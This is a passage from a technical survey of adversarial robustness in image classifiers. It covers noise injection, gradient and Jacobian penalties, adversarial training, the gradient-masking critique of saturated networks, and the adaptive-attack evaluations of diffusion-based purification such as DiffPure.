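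Noise can be more efficient when it is concentrated along the directions in which perturbations change a network's activations. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, using a small convolutional network that classifies pictures of clothing. They measured how perturbed images changed the activations in one layer, added noise with the same pattern of variation to that layer, and retrained the later layers. With this noise in the second layer, the network's accuracy was 54% under a strong attack that could change each pixel by at most 0.10, compared with 26% for equally strong noise spread evenly over all directions.

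The pattern could also be found without the attack, by measuring the response to images with Gaussian noise. This worked about as well, and slightly better against the strongest attacks. This makes sense because the earlier layers amplify random noise most in the directions to which they are most sensitive. The advantage of patterned noise over evenly spread noise depended on the layer where it was added. In the first layer, evenly spread noise gave 50% accuracy and patterned noise 49%.

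Adding noise can also make a robust model worse. *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) started from an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier whose robust accuracy was 46.99% when each pixel could change by up to 8/255. Adding Gaussian noise to its inputs at test time reduced this to 39.04%. Robust accuracy rose to 69.99% after small modules were inserted and trained on perturbations chosen to raise the loss under the noise. Some of this gain may come from the noise making the model harder to attack, since each noise sample gives the attacker a different gradient. When the attack averaged over more samples, the accuracy of the model with the modules fell.

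## Gradient penalties on whole classifiers

The Deep Contractive Network penalised each layer separately because taking derivatives through the whole network seemed to require too much computation. The main fault of the layer-wise penalty is that it penalises amplification even when a later layer cancels it. A penalty on the whole classifier avoids this. The idea is older than the contractive autoencoder, and later work made it practical for large networks.

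### Double backpropagation

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun published the method in 1992, to improve accuracy on new data. Let ℓ(x) be the classification loss on an image x with its correct label, and ∇ℓ(x) the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. The objective is:

minimise the average of ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂² over the weights

Backpropagation is the standard way to compute derivatives in a network, working backwards from the loss. Double backpropagation is so named because it does this twice. The first pass computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the second goes back through that computation to find how the weights affect the penalty.

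Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this penalty as a defence on pictures of digits, house numbers and letters. The penalised networks resisted adversarial examples computed for other networks, and under large perturbations they generally did better than adversarially trained ones. But they seemed vulnerable to perturbations computed against them, which may be partly because Ross and Doshi-Velez chose λ by accuracy on transferred examples. Perturbations that fooled the penalised networks also fooled all the others, and some changed a digit so much that it looked like the wrong class.

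A penalty on the loss gradient has a further weakness, which Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, point out. The gradient can be small just because the loss is small. Let J be the Jacobian of the network's logits, the class scores before their conversion to probabilities. For the usual cross-entropy loss,

∇ℓ(x) = Jᵀ(p − t)

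where p contains the predicted probabilities and t is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, no entry of p − t is larger than 0.001. The penalty then hardly constrains J, even if the logits react strongly to the image.

### Penalising the Jacobian

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised J itself. They justified this with an estimate of the distance d from an image to the nearest decision boundary. If m is the gap between the correct class's logit and the next highest, then to first order

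d ≥ m / (√2 ‖J‖)

where ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm. With a gap of 5 and a norm of 10, d is at least 0.35, and halving the norm without changing the gap doubles this figure. The estimate is not a guarantee, because it treats the network as linear around the image.

They first trained each network without the penalty and then added it in a second phase, which gave better accuracy than using it from the start. They measured robustness with DeepFool, a search that repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and steps to the nearest boundary. The table gives the average L2 norm of the resulting perturbations as a percentage of the image's norm.

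| Defence | MNIST accuracy (%) | MNIST perturbation (%) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 perturbation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.08 | 20.67 | 88.79 | 1.21 |
| Adversarial training | 99.03 | 22.38 | 88.88 | 1.23 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 99.25 | 23.43 | 88.56 | 1.43 |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44 | 34.24 | 89.16 | 3.42 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.00 | 36.29 | 88.49 | 6.03 |

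The Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the perturbation needed to change the classifier's prediction on CIFAR-10 without reducing accuracy, but that perturbation was still small, at 3.42% of the image's norm. The adversarial training in this comparison followed the early method of Goodfellow and colleagues, so the table provides little evidence of how the penalty compares with later, stronger versions.

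Jakubovitz and Giryes also tried penalising the derivatives of the features one or two layers before the output, which is closer to what a contractive autoencoder does. The resulting networks were generally less robust than those trained with a penalty on the derivatives of the class scores.

### Estimating the norm with one random direction

The exact Jacobian norm takes one backward pass for each class, or 1,000 passes for ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, replaced these with an estimate from a single pass. The program draws a random vector v of length 1 with one entry per class, and multiplies it by the logits to get a single number. Backpropagating from this number gives v·J, and with C classes

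‖J‖² = C × average of ‖v·J‖² over random v

With two classes and a Jacobian whose singular values are 2 and 0.1, the squared norm is 4.01. A random vector v aligned with the first singular direction gives an estimate of 8, and one aligned with the second gives 0.02. Single estimates are therefore poor, but their average is correct, and each training step already averages over many images. With batches of 100 images, one random vector per image worked almost as well as the exact norm. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on MNIST and up to twice as long on CIFAR-10. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already used such projections, but to improve accuracy.

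On MNIST, the penalty reduced the average Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1 and left accuracy at about 99%. On CIFAR-10, the norm fell from 115 to 4.0 and accuracy from 76.8% to 75.4%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the norm to 184 but gave the best accuracy of any single method, 80.7%. A small Jacobian therefore doesn't always go with low error in classifiers, although Rifai and colleagues reported a strong correlation between the two for pretrained encoders.

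Hoffman and colleagues found that the penalty could typically double the distance needed to fool a network without much loss of accuracy. On MNIST it also made networks more robust than adversarial training did, but the comparison favored the penalty, because their adversarial training used one-step perturbations of at most 0.01 per pixel, while one of the test attacks could change each pixel by 0.125. In preliminary tests on ImageNet, the penalty helped against adversarial perturbations but did not visibly help against random noise.

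### Adversarial training and its first-order link

Adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst allowed perturbation δ:

minimise over the weights the average of [ maximum of ℓ(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximum has no exact solution for a deep network, so the program approximates it by searching. The usual method, projected gradient descent, changes every pixel by a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the limit, and repeats. The program then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Each step of the search requires another forward and backward pass through the network, which makes the method slow.

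The connection to gradient penalties comes from replacing the loss near x with its linear approximation. If gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel i, then

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

Each pixel can change by at most ε in either direction, and the pixels don't constrain one another. The worst choice for pixel i is therefore ε if gᵢ is positive and −ε if it is negative. Either way the pixel adds ε|gᵢ|, so

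maximum of ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε Σᵢ |gᵢ| = ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

To first order, adversarial training with an L-infinity limit is training on clean images with a penalty on the L1 norm of the loss gradient. For example, if the loss has derivatives 0.3 and −0.4 with respect to two pixels, and each pixel can change by at most 0.1, the worst change is (0.1, −0.1), which adds 0.07 to the loss. With an L2 limit of ε, the worst perturbation points along the gradient and adds ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂, which is 0.05 in the example when ε is 0.1.

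Drucker and LeCun's penalty uses the squared L2 norm instead. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, show that the square appears when a term for the perturbation's size is subtracted from the attacker's gain, rather than the size having a fixed limit. If that term is ‖δ‖²/(2κ), the best linear attack is δ = κ∇ℓ(x), and its gain minus the term is κ‖∇ℓ(x)‖²/2.

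In Bishop's result for random noise, the first-order term averages to zero, but with a chosen perturbation it survives.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) tested the link between the size of the loss gradient and adversarial vulnerability on CIFAR-10. They trained convolutional networks with the same architecture using L1 or L2 gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training, or adversarial training with projected gradient descent, each at many strengths. All the methods gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The average size of the loss gradient predicted a network's vulnerability almost exactly, regardless of the training method. However, the test perturbations were at most 0.5% of the pixel range, and a linear approximation is most accurate for small changes.

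They also corrected Goodfellow and colleagues' estimate of how vulnerability grows with the number of pixels n. A network's initial weights are usually scaled down by √n, so the shift in the output grows with √n rather than n. Vulnerability still grew at about this rate after training when they enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels, except in networks with strong adversarial training.

### When the linear approximation fails

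The approximation can fail badly for the images that a network classifies most confidently. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct logit leads by 7, but this lead shrinks by 10 per unit of L2 distance in the worst direction. The cross-entropy loss is 0.0009, and its gradient has length 0.009. The linear formula predicts that a perturbation of length 1 in that direction will add 0.009 to the loss. Instead, the correct logit ends up 3 behind, the label changes and the loss rises to 3.05. The logits are linear in this example, so the error comes entirely from the curvature of the loss.

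Finlay and Oberman avoid this problem by working with the lead m of the correct output over the best wrong one. Let g be the gradient of m, and let ω(ε) be the largest error of the linear approximation for perturbations up to size ε. No such perturbation can change the label if

m ≥ ε‖g‖ + ω(ε)

where ‖g‖ is the L1 norm for L-infinity limits and the L2 norm for L2 limits. A gradient penalty acts directly on only one of the three quantities. Dividing all the outputs by 100 makes the gradient 100 times smaller, but it divides the lead by 100 too and changes no decision on any image. Training on the classification loss works against this, because that loss rewards a large lead.

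The third quantity, ω(ε), is a particular problem in ReLU networks. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 100(x − 0.01)). At x = 0 its output, slope and second derivative are all zero, but at x = 0.05 its output is 4. Even a curvature penalty like that of the higher-order contractive autoencoder would miss the kink if it were computed only at x = 0.

One remedy is to measure the loss at a second point. Finlay and Oberman approximated the gradient's length by taking a step of size h from x along the gradient to x′ and computing (ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x))/h, so a kink between the two points affects the penalty. The method also needs no second backpropagation, so training on ImageNet took 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, only about 50% longer than ordinary training. In practice they could only estimate ω(ε) from samples, so their bound is a useful guide but isn't proven.

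The effect of a penalty on training images may also fail to carry over to new ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients shrank on the training images during training but grew on the test images, and that this discrepancy was larger for larger images.

Wu and Li give the first bound on this gap for Jacobian penalties. Since no entry of p − t exceeds 1 in absolute value, the L1 norm of the loss gradient is at most the sum of the absolute entries of J. Adding ε times this sum to the loss therefore gives an upper bound on the first-order adversarial loss. They prove that, with high probability, the penalised loss on new data exceeds its average on the training data by at most the sum of two terms. One depends on how flexible the network is when training keeps its Jacobian small, and the other shrinks as the training set grows.

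This theory supports using the penalty but does not guarantee robustness, because it bounds the penalised loss rather than the true adversarial loss. Wu and Li also multiply the penalty by an adjustable factor because the full penalty may be too strong, and when that factor is below 1, the penalised loss may not be an upper bound. In their MNIST experiments, smaller Jacobian norms went along with better generalisation on both clean and perturbed images.

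### The saturated networks of 2017

Aran Nayebi and Surya Ganguli also wanted a small Jacobian, but thought the full penalty would take too much computation. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, they instead pushed the units into saturation, using a penalty that Goroshin and LeCun had designed for autoencoders in 2013. For a sigmoid unit with output h, they penalised the slope h(1 − h). They drew inspiration from the switch-like behaviour of the branches of biological neurons.

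A saturated convolutional network appeared very robust to a one-step attack that changed each MNIST pixel by 0.25. It classified 98.45% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 83.83% for an adversarially trained network and 5.62% for an ordinary one. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained their own saturated networks and found that the attack failed because every entry of the gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of the images. The attack moves each pixel according to the sign of its derivative, so it left these images unchanged.

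The zeros came from rounding. A sigmoid unit with input 40 has a slope of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, but its output is so close to 1 that a computer stores it as 1 and calculates the slope as 0. Scaling the input down to 4 gives an output of 0.98 and a slope of 0.018. Brendel and Bethge made the sigmoids less steep in this way while they computed the perturbation, then gave the perturbed images to the original saturated network. Its accuracy fell from 96.6% under the simple attack to 1.7%, slightly below the 2.5% of an ordinary network. A similar change to the attack on a saturated ReLU network reduced that network's accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%.

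This was gradient masking. The comment removes most of the reason to believe that the original networks were robust, though it does not prove that they were equally weak, since Brendel and Bethge did not have the source code. The comment also matters for the contractive autoencoder, because most of its units were saturated. To rule out gradient masking, a tester also needs attacks that do not rely on the model's own gradients.

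### ImageNet and smooth activations

For years, gradient penalties looked inferior to adversarial training on large datasets. Finlay and Oberman considered their penalty competitive, but Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba judged in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) that no earlier penalty had been competitive on ImageNet. They came close to matching adversarial training there with almost exactly the first-order formula, a weighted sum of the loss and the L1 norm of its gradient, computed only on clean images.

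Their classifier was a Swin transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates nearby patches to one another. They started from weights already trained on ImageNet and tested the classifier with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes some that don't use gradients. The table shows accuracy in per cent for each limit on how much an attack could change a pixel.

| Training | Clean images | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
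|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

The penalty gave 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255. It took 1.85 seconds per batch, about 63% of the 2.94 seconds for adversarial training with a three-step search. Ordinary training took 0.75 seconds. The gap between the two defences widens as the perturbations grow, as expected from a first-order method. But the adversarial training targeted 4/255 throughout, and a version that targeted smaller perturbations might have done better in the other columns. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy to about 76%.

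Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the success to smooth activation functions. Swin transformers use the GELU, which resembles a ReLU but has a gradual bend where the ReLU has a kink. To test the explanation, they replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, with GELUs or with SiLUs, another smooth function. Then they trained each version in both ways.

| Activation | Penalty: clean (%) | Penalty: robust at 4/255 (%) | Adversarial training: clean (%) | Adversarial training: robust at 4/255 (%) |
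|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Switching from ReLU to GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the gradient penalty but only 1 point with adversarial training. The ReLU network trained with the penalty also lost most of its accuracy on clean images, so training itself had failed.

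This can happen because the slope of a ReLU jumps between 0 and 1, so a small change in a unit's offset usually leaves the slope unchanged. Because the penalty depends on the slopes, gradient descent gets no signal to move a kink away from an image. With a GELU, the slope changes gradually, which provides that signal. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues still trained ReLU networks successfully with gradient penalties, perhaps because their perturbations were much smaller and a weaker penalty was enough to resist them.

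Smoothness may not be the whole explanation. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) studied a related problem in a vision transformer: how to keep small perturbations from changing the map of which image regions influenced a prediction. With a modified attention mechanism, its method improved robustness only when the model used GELUs. The paper does not establish why Softplus, a closely related smooth function, behaves differently.

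The gradient's direction matters as well as its size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another Swin transformer to concentrate the gradient of a class score on the edges in the image, without penalising the gradient's size. Its robust accuracy at 4/255 was 35.02%, well below that of the other two defences but far above the 0% from ordinary training.

The best robust accuracy listed for ImageNet at 4/255 is 59.56%, from a larger Swin transformer with adversarial training. That figure dates from 2024, so newer models may have passed it. The same architecture with ordinary training classified 86.13% of clean images correctly, compared with 78.53% for the robust version. A change of 4/255 is less than 2% of the range from black to white, but it caused errors on about a quarter of the images that the robust model had classified correctly.

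## Cleaning the input before classification, from autoencoders to diffusion models

Unlike gradient penalties and adversarial training, which change the classifier, purification cleans the input and leaves the classifier unchanged. Gu and Rigazio's 2014 denoising autoencoder did this, but it made the system easier to fool for an attacker who knew about it. Later researchers built much better denoisers, but each raised the question of how much protection remains when the attacker computes perturbations through both the denoiser and the classifier.

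### Autoencoders as filters

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) trained autoencoders only on ordinary images, so they needed no examples of attacks. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the defense's two stages. A detector first compares an image with its reconstruction and rejects the image if the reconstruction error is above a threshold, or if the classifier's predicted probabilities for the two versions differ too much. An image that passes goes through another autoencoder, the reformer, which should move it towards the data manifold before it reaches the classifier. The detector is meant to handle large perturbations and the reformer small ones.

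The detector assumes that unusual images have a high reconstruction error, which isn't always true, as Alain and Bengio's spiral experiment had shown.

Meng and Chen also prepared for an attacker who knows something about the defence. They trained a collection of autoencoders, and according to *Security Matters* (2018), the program picks one at random as the reformer for each new image. The attacker then can't be sure which network to compute gradients through.

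MagNet did well against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that, even in that easier setting, MagNet was less effective against perturbations chosen for a small L1 size (the sum of the absolute pixel changes). Adaptive evaluations later overturned the main result.

Liao, Liang and colleagues instead changed the denoiser's training loss in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). They observed that the difference between an image and its adversarial version is tiny in the pixels but grows in the classifier's later layers. A denoiser trained on pixel errors can therefore remove most of the perturbation and still leave a remainder that the classifier amplifies. They trained the denoiser to make the classifier's top-level outputs for the cleaned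 image match those for the original image, which addresses Gu and Rigazio's objection to pixel losses.

The denoiser did not protect the classifier from new attacks. It is an ordinary network without randomness, so gradients pass through it easily. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) shows altered ImageNet photographs that the defended classifier assigns to randomly chosen wrong classes, even though no pixel was changed by more than 4/255. Liao and colleagues had trained the denoiser to undo the perturbations in its training data, and a new search could find others.

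### DiffPure

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, replaced the autoencoder with a diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps. Their method, DiffPure, works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image x, giving x̃ = √α x + √(1 − α) ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and α sets the noise level.
2. Run the diffusion model backwards from that noise level to zero. In the standard version, each step removes some noise and adds a little fresh noise.
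3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

On CIFAR-10, the usual setting is a tenth of the full noising process, which makes α about 0.9. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.16 per colour value, where 1 is the whole range. A perturbation limited to 8/255 changes each value by at most 0.031, about a fifth of that standard deviation, so the noise should mask it.

Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and perturbed images move closer together as the noise increases. But too much noise erases the features that show what is in the image, so the noise level is a compromise. The proof applies to whole distributions, so it does not guarantee that any particular perturbed image returns to its own class.

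DiffPure needs no retraining of the classifier and no prior knowledge of the attack. It also seemed to beat adversarial training by up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

### From 70.64% to 16.8%

An adaptive test of DiffPure needs gradients through about a hundred denoising steps, and storing every intermediate result takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient with little memory by solving a second equation. They reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

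Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that the adjoint method's gradients were inaccurate, because the method is only as accurate as its numerical solver. They approximated the denoising process with fewer, larger steps so that they could backpropagate through it directly. They also averaged the gradient over 20 noise samples at each of 200 attack steps. This attack reduced robust accuracy to 46.84%.

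Two other groups then tested attackers who also knew the noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) got 16.80% in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, and Yuezhang and Wei (2025) got 23.7% in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, which they have since revised. Both groups used DDPM, a discrete-step diffusion model, instead of DiffPure's continuous-time model. In the table, "averaged" means the attacker averaged gradients over several draws of the noise.

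| Study | Purifier | Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | DiffPure | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim | DiffPure | Averaged, adjoint gradients | 74.38 |
| Lee and Kim | DiffPure | AutoAttack, direct gradients | 63.60 |
| Lee and Kim | DiffPure | Averaged, direct gradients | 46.84 |
| Liu and colleagues | DiffPure | Averaged, 200 steps | 48.93 |
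| Liu and colleagues | DDPM | Averaged, 20 steps | 47.27 |
| Liu and colleagues | DDPM | Noise known | 16.80 |
| Yuezhang and Wei | DDPM | Averaged, 40 steps | 59.3 |
| Yuezhang and Wei | DDPM | Noise known | 23.7 |

These settings differ too much to read the column as one steady decline. The groups used between 512 and 1,024 test images and different numbers of attack steps. Yuezhang and Wei used a step size of about 0.27/255 and Liu and colleagues used 2/255, which may be one reason the averaged attack did less damage in Yuezhang and Wei's study. But the comparisons within each study are clear. In Lee and Kim's study, robustness fell 28 points from better gradients alone. In the other two, it fell another 30 to 36 points when the attacker knew the noise.

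Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew only part of the noise. Robust accuracy was 45.41% when the attacker knew only the noise that DiffPure adds at the start, and 35.25% when the attacker knew only the noise from the denoising steps. Most of the loss in robust accuracy came when the attacker knew both. In the same test with DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise while denoising, knowing the starting noise was enough to remove nearly all the robustness.

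### Is it fair to fix the randomness?

A real attacker usually can't know which random numbers the defender will draw. From this point of view, 46.84% is a reasonable estimate, and 16.8% applies to an attack that is rarely possible. Liu and colleagues found some support for this view when they gave the attacker 128 possible noise patterns and let the attack average over all of them. The resulting perturbations raised the loss much less than perturbations made for one known pattern, so no single direction seems to work against every draw.

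The case for fixing the noise is that DiffPure classifies each image after a single draw, so the purifier with that particular noise makes the decision. An averaged attack targets the average over many draws, which nobody deploys. (Averaging the predictions themselves is a different method, randomized smoothing, and it can give a guarantee.) Yuezhang and Wei therefore describe the averaged attack as a transfer attack, computed for one system and tried on another. They found that its perturbations had a correlation of only 0.17 with those computed for the actual noise, compared with 0.08 for perturbations computed with a different fixed draw.

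They call the gap between the two accuracies gradient masking, because damaging perturbations exist but the attacker's gradients don't lead to them. Liu and colleagues give more weight to the protection from randomness, but agree that the purifier itself is poor at removing adversarial perturbations. They also note that the stricter test would be realistic if an attacker learned the random number generator's seed.

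Another reason for caution is that an attacker may be able to submit the same image repeatedly. If a perturbed image causes an error on 10% of draws, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

By contrast, *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) credits most of DiffPure's defence to the denoising, because a version with a single fixed seed kept 67% robustness, compared with 88% for the random version. However, 88% is close to the 89.26% that Liu and colleagues measured for DiffPure on clean images, so the attack probably had almost no effect on the random version. A stronger attack might well have lowered the figure for the fixed seed too.

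For a bank deciding whether to deploy DiffPure, the version with random noise is the relevant one, provided that attackers get few attempts. Testing what denoising itself does to a perturbation requires fixed noise, because random noise also makes the attack harder and the two effects can't be told apart. Some robustness remains even with fixed noise, whereas Liu and colleagues' classifier had a robust accuracy of 0% without purification.

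### Purified images are farther from the original

Yuezhang and Wei measured the distances and found that purified images are further from the clean images than the adversarial inputs were. This contradicts the obvious explanation for the remaining robustness, which is that the diffusion model restores the clean image or at least something closer to it. Nie and colleagues had described their purified images as matching the clean ones.

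On CIFAR-10, the perturbed images were initially at an average L2 distance of 1.08 from the clean ones. The added noise increased this to about 9, and denoising reduced it only to 3.64. The largest change to any colour value grew from 0.031 to 0.316. A measure of visible similarity, which equals 1 for identical images, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The distances also grew on ImageNet and with other samplers.

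Adversarial perturbations are not special in this respect. Random perturbations of length 1.00 ended up 3.60 away from the clean image. Purification brought images closer only when the random perturbation was large:

| Distance before purification | Distance after purification |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 8.0 | 5.3 |
| 16.1 | 9.3 |

This makes sense for a denoiser, because the added noise destroys fine detail and the model fills in plausible detail that may not match the original. Purification helps when the input was already damaged more than this, as with the heavily masked digits of 2008. An adversarial perturbation, however, is much smaller than the error the purifier itself introduces.

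In Nie and colleagues' theory for DiffPure, the upper limit on the distance between the purified and clean images is the size of the perturbation plus terms that grow with the noise. This limit is lowest without purification, so the theory does not guarantee that purification brings an image closer to the clean one.

Yuezhang and Wei also tested whether purified images as a group match clean ones better, using the FID, which measures the distance between two sets of images. Purification lowered the FID, but a lower FID did not consistently go with higher robust accuracy across samplers and noise levels.

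### Shrinking the neighbourhood

Purification pulls nearby images closer together when the noise is the same for every image. Yuezhang and Wei took random points around a clean image, at a typical distance of 1.00 from their centre, and purified them all with one fixed draw of noise. The results formed a cluster with a radius of 0.24. When they purified a single clean image with many different draws, the results spread out to a radius of 3.28. The purifier's own noise contributed about 170 times as much variance to the output as the changes in the input did.

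The clean image moves a long way, and nearby images move with it. The perturbed image therefore ends up far from the original but close to where the clean image would have gone with the same noise. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly after the move, it will probably label the perturbed one correctly too.

Yuezhang and Wei measure the shrinkage with a ratio. For a purifier f with fixed noise, a clean image x and a small random perturbation η, it is

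‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

averaged over η. Rifai and colleagues plotted the same kind of ratio in their contraction curves of 2011, with an encoder in place of the purifier. A ratio of 0.25 means that purification cuts the distance between two nearby images to a quarter.

The table shows this ratio and the robust accuracy with known noise for three versions of the purifier. The reverse-only version skips the first step and denoises the image without adding noise to it. DDIM adds noise only in the first step.

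| Denoising steps | Ratio: DDIM | Ratio: DDPM | Ratio: reverse-only | Robust (%): DDIM | Robust (%): DDPM | Robust (%): reverse-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.641 | 0.552 | 0.461 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 0.499 | 0.420 | 0.355 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 0.364 | 0.299 | 0.248 | 2.2 | 8.6 | 18.5 |
| 100 | 0.281 | 0.231 | 0.195 | 10.9 | 23.7 | 34.9 |
| 150 | 0.241 | 0.201 | 0.177 | 15.6 | 35.3 | 43.0 |

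Stronger shrinkage goes with higher robust accuracy in every version, and the three versions fall close to a single curve. The reverse-only purifier does better than DDPM at every setting, even though it adds no noise at the start. This is hard to explain if purification helps by masking the perturbation with noise.

The curve's shape follows from how the classifier responds to perturbations of different sizes. If a purifier with a ratio of 0.231 receives a perturbation of 8/255, the change that reaches the classifier is about as large as a perturbation of 1.8/255. Robust accuracy should therefore equal the share of images that the bare classifier still gets right at that smaller size. The bare classifier gets few CIFAR-10 images right after a change of 4/255 but many after one of 1.5/255, so accuracy rises steeply once the ratio falls below about 0.3.

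Yuezhang and Wei used this reasoning to predict robust accuracy without attacking the purifier. For 100 steps, the predicted and measured accuracies were 26.0% and 23.7% for DDPM, 40.9% and 34.9% for reverse-only, and 10.6% and 10.9% for DDIM.

The agreement is better than one might expect, since the ratio comes from random perturbations and an attacker can look for a direction that shrinks less. The predictions for DDPM and reverse-only are too high, but not by much, which suggests that the attack found few directions that both survive purification and strongly affect the classifier. The evidence so far covers one dataset and one classifier. Yuezhang and Wei made predictions for ImageNet but lacked the computing power to test them with full gradients.

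### Along the manifold and away from it

The shrinkage comes from the score, which a diffusion model learns by denoising. For Gaussian data, a small step of size h along the score multiplies a perturbation in a direction with variance σ² by

1 − h/σ²

The thin streak of data from the earlier example has variance 1 along it and 0.0001 across it. If h is 0.00001, each step multiplies a perturbation across the streak by 0.9 and one along it by 0.99999. After 20 steps, 12% of the perturbation across the streak remains, compared with more than 99.9% of the one along it.

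Yuezhang and Wei extend this to diffusion models. Adding the noise shrinks differences between images by at most a tenth, so nearly all the shrinkage must happen during denoising. They show that a denoising step shrinks a random perturbation when the score converges, meaning its vectors point inwards on average. If the score changes quickly in most directions and slowly in a few, denoising shrinks off-manifold changes and largely preserves on-manifold ones.

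Yuezhang and Wei checked this by following a random perturbation through the process. It first shrank at the rate predicted for off-manifold directions. The shrinkage then slowed towards the on-manifold rate, which is close to zero, as expected if the remaining perturbation lies mostly along the manifold. This supports the account only indirectly, because they did not construct on-manifold perturbations and measure how much of them survived. They also define on-manifold directions as those in which the score changes slowly, so part of the result follows from the definition.

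Rifai and colleagues hoped their 2011 contractive autoencoder would have the same geometry. The diffusion model achieves it without a penalty on derivatives, as the link between denoising and contraction would suggest. One of their objections to denoising was that a classifier on top of the encoder doesn't benefit from stability in the decoder. This objection doesn't apply to purification, because the classifier receives the decoded image and so benefits from the stability of the whole reconstruction.

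Autoencoders and diffusion models both purify an image by moving it toward the data manifold, so they leave perturbations along the manifold in place. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and Yuezhang and Wei's simulation assumed 40 on-manifold directions. A random perturbation would have only about 11% of its length in those 40 directions, but an attacker could put all of it there, and the purifier would not remove it. Whether such a perturbation can be small and still change the label depends on how close the classes are along the manifold, which the shrinkage ratio does not measure.

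### Training the purifier against the classifier

Gu and Rigazio had recommended training the denoiser and classifier together, and Liu and colleagues tried something close to this. They repeatedly computed perturbations that made the classifier fail on the denoised image, reshaped them to look more like Gaussian noise, and fine-tuned the diffusion model to remove them.

Robust accuracy under the averaged attack rose from 47.27% to 51.46% for the DDPM purifier and from 55.96% to 62.11% for DiffPure. Fine-tuning on clean images gave no gain. The improvement also appeared when the attacker knew the noise, so more confusing gradients cannot fully explain it. It carried over to classifiers not used in the training. The gains were modest, and on ImageNet they were about one percentage point or less.

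### Other explanations

The two effects, randomness and shrinkage, suggest another explanation for some published results. In *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) varied the share of fresh noise in each denoising step from none to all. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose steadily as the share increased, and they recommend the most random version as a stronger defence. They measured this with an averaged attack and unknown noise, so the gain could be largely masking.

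The same doubt applies to *NADD*, in which Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) use much more noise than DiffPure. To keep the image recognisable, they steer the purified version to between a minimum and a maximum distance from the input. They reason that many other points right around an adversarial example also have the wrong label. This fits the finding that purified images need not be close to the original. They report a robust accuracy of 44.23% on ImageNet at 4/255 and say that the method does not rely on obscuring gradients. But that figure comes from AutoAttack, which was 17 points less effective than an averaged attack in Lee and Kim's test of DiffPure. It is also below the 51.58% that a Swin transformer reached with a gradient penalty at the same limit, although the classifiers may not be comparable.

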